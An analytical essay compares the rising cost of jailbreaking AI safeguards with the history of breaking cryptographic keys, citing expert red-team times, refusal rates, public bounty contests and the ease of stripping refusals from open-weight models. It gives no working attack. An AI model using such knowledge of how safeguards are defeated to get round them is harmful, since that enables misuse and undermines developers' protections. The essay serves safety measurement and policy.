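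Open-weight models are more like DES. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't repair them, so the target stays fixed and researchers could track the price of breaking it over time. But there is little left to track, since users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any classifier. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

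### Safeguards that became harder to defeat

At least one kind of AI safeguard has gained safety margin over time, whereas the margin of DES could only shrink. The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, for misuse in biology. An expert defeated the first in ten minutes. The second took over seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak, because no public one worked. That is about 40 times as much effort, equivalent to adding a little over five bits to a key.

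At an assumed $200 per hour, the price of finding a universal jailbreak rose from about $33 to $1,400. This would deter casual misuse, and the institute expects novices to need far longer than its experts. It would hardly deter an organised group, and once someone has found a universal jailbreak, others can use it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it.

Two measurements can't establish a trend. If the effort grew 40-fold every six months, defeating a system two years after the second one would take about 18 million hours. The six hours for GPT-5.5 don't suggest such growth, though they concern hacking and so don't belong in the same series. Davies also reports a comparison in which biological requests took five hours and other harmful requests ten minutes, so the progress depends heavily on which requests the tester chooses.

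The improvement came mostly from the developers' work on safeguards. Across the models in a public attack competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the differences in robustness. A developer therefore can't count on the next model being safer just because it is more capable, and the effort needed to attack a model could fall again if a company spent less on safeguards.

OpenAI has reported progress in a different unit, the share of requests refused. On its own collection of hacking jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell almost fivefold. This measures how well a model resists attacks OpenAI had already collected, but not how long a determined person would need to find a new one.

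### The case for measuring the price anyway

Despite these differences, researchers can still measure how much effort an attack takes on a given date. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured it in computing, and the institute measured it in hours. Lenstra could use Moore's law to choose key lengths even though it, too, didn't rest on a theory of why chips improve. A series of dated measurements for AI safeguards would be much better than the present mixture of hours, refusal rates and counts of jailbreaks.

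Contests like RSA's could be one way to collect such data, and AI companies already run similar ones. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic offered the public rewards for attacking its safeguards. SC Media reported about 100,000 attempts, which took an estimated 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak. Two jailbreaks worked for specific, simpler tasks.

If testers found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, finding none in 1,000 hours would mean, with 95% confidence, that one takes more than about 330 hours to find on average. That would be a big improvement on seven hours. But the attempts averaged 36 seconds, so many were probably quick tries by people with little experience. Blaze made the same objection to the DES contests, where using many poorly suited computers made the search look harder than it was. An attacker with better tools or inside knowledge might need much less time.

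Anthropic has given government testers in the US and Britain more help than a public contest would, including direct access to the classifiers' scores. It says that such sustained testing uncovers more complex weaknesses than single evaluations do. A price from a public contest should therefore be reported alongside one from well-informed testers.

Secrecy is a harder problem for AI contests than it was for RSA. RSA could announce the winning key because it decrypted only one test message. A published universal jailbreak could help people misuse the model until the developer fixed it, so the organiser would have to publish the price and keep the method private. Outsiders would then have to trust the organiser's judgement that the attack was real, whereas anyone could check RSA's winning keys.

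These problems seem manageable, and public contests are worth running if the organiser fixes the rules in advance. The organiser should define success precisely, use the same kinds of request each time, and record the hours spent by every entrant, including those who fail. It should also keep one old version of a system, with its safeguards, available for repeated contests. Results for that version would show how much less effort attacks take over time, and results for each new release would show whether developers are keeping ahead of attackers. Testing only the newest systems would mix the two effects.

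Policymakers would still have to use the results more cautiously than cryptographers used the DES record. Lenstra's formula overestimated the required key length by five to seven bits, which did no harm because a few extra bits are almost no burden. A developer can't add a similar margin to safeguards in case a forecast is wrong. The institute warns that its trends report "should not be read as a forecast".

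Governments and companies can still use a price to inform decisions they can revisit within months, such as whether a new model's safeguards are good enough for release. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay cheap, widespread misuse and give others time to prepare. Open-weight models are four to eight months behind closed ones, according to its report, so a safeguard on a closed model may only need to stay expensive to defeat for about that long.
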